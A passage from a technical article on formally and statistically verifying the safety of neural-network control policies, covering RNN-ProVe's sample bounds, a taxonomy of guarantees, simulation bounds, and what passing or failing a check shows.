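N ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

samples. RNN-ProVe applies this once to the accepted vectors and once to the examples that measure the classifier's accuracy. The total margin is the classifier's measured error rate plus the two values of ε. For a margin of 5 percentage points at 99.9% confidence, with a classifier that is wrong 1% of the time, each ε can be 2 points and each δ 0.0005. This takes 10,368 accepted vectors and as many test examples, however long the memory vector is.

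The theorem doesn't quite fit the numbers in the table. It bounds the error in the share of all vectors that are both possible and bad, but RNN-ProVe reports the share of accepted vectors that are bad. Because there are fewer accepted vectors, the classifier's errors have a larger effect on this share. On the 16×16 grid, the classifier accepted 12.7% of the vectors and had an error rate of 1.64%. If this rate also holds for random vectors, then in the worst case every error is a possible vector that leads to a collision but that the classifier rejected. The true share would then be about 12% instead of 0.79%, far outside the stated margin of 2.61 points. On the 4×4 grid, where Marzari and Marchesini could determine exactly which vectors are possible, the true share was 1.44%, almost the same as the estimate.

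A developer can't compare even an accurate share with the threshold α, because the share is not a safety probability. It counts all possible vectors equally, although some histories are much more likely than others, and it leaves out how often the robot reaches the state.

### Four kinds of guarantee

In their survey, Marzari and colleagues classify verification methods by whether the guarantee is exact or statistical and by whether it covers a single decision or a whole run. An exact guarantee can still be about a probability. For example, COOL-MC computes the probability of an accident from the whole chain, up to a small numerical error, whereas a statistical method bases its answer on a sample and has a small probability of being wrong.

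| | Single decision | Whole run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | no input in a given region leads to the forbidden action | the accident probability is at most 1 − α (COOL-MC, barrier certificates) |
| Statistical | with 99% confidence, only a small share of inputs or memory vectors lead to it (RNN-ProVe) | with 99% confidence, the accident probability is at most 1 − α (simulation) |

The most mature tools check single decisions. For example, they can prove that a robot with an obstacle straight ahead never moves forward, as long as the noise in its distance sensor stays within given limits. Many compute a region guaranteed to contain all of the network's outputs for those inputs. If this region excludes the forbidden action, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the tool divides the inputs into smaller sets and tries again, which can take exponentially many rounds.

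Statistical methods can be much faster than exact ones. According to the survey, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to find every input for which an aircraft collision-avoidance network acts unsafely, while a sampling method covered 90.5% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds.

These tools need no model of the environment, so they don't depend on the first premise, but they can't show that a whole run is safe. A robot that never drives towards an obstacle may still slide into one on a wet floor. Errors that are harmless at each step can also add up over a long run.

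Simulation covers whole runs and works for any policy, including a recurrent one, as long as each run has a time limit. If n independent runs produce no accident, the accident probability is at most ln(1/δ)/n with confidence 1 − δ. For example, 691 runs without an accident are enough to show with 99.9% confidence that the probability is at most 1%. Simulation is less practical when accidents are rare. Showing at the same confidence that a platelet policy's stockout risk is as low as the best possible, 3·10⁻¹⁰, would take more than 20 billion runs without a stockout. Storm calculates risks this small by solving equations.

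### What a pass or a failure settles

If a trained network passes an exact check over whole runs, that proves some policy meets the threshold in this model. This settles the existence problem for that model and threshold, even if the problem is undecidable in general. Passing a statistical check supports the same conclusion only with the stated confidence, and passing a check of single decisions doesn't support it.

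A failed check gives no information about other policies. If the operator requires a safety probability of 0.99, the platelet and bridge networks both fail, although far safer policies exist for both problems. The sepsis network fails a required survival probability of 0.9, which no policy can meet. The failed checks look the same in all three cases, and the only way to tell them apart with Storm is to solve the full MDP.

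When the MDP is too large for that, or the agent can't see the state, only a separate upper bound on the performance of all policies can show that further training won't help.
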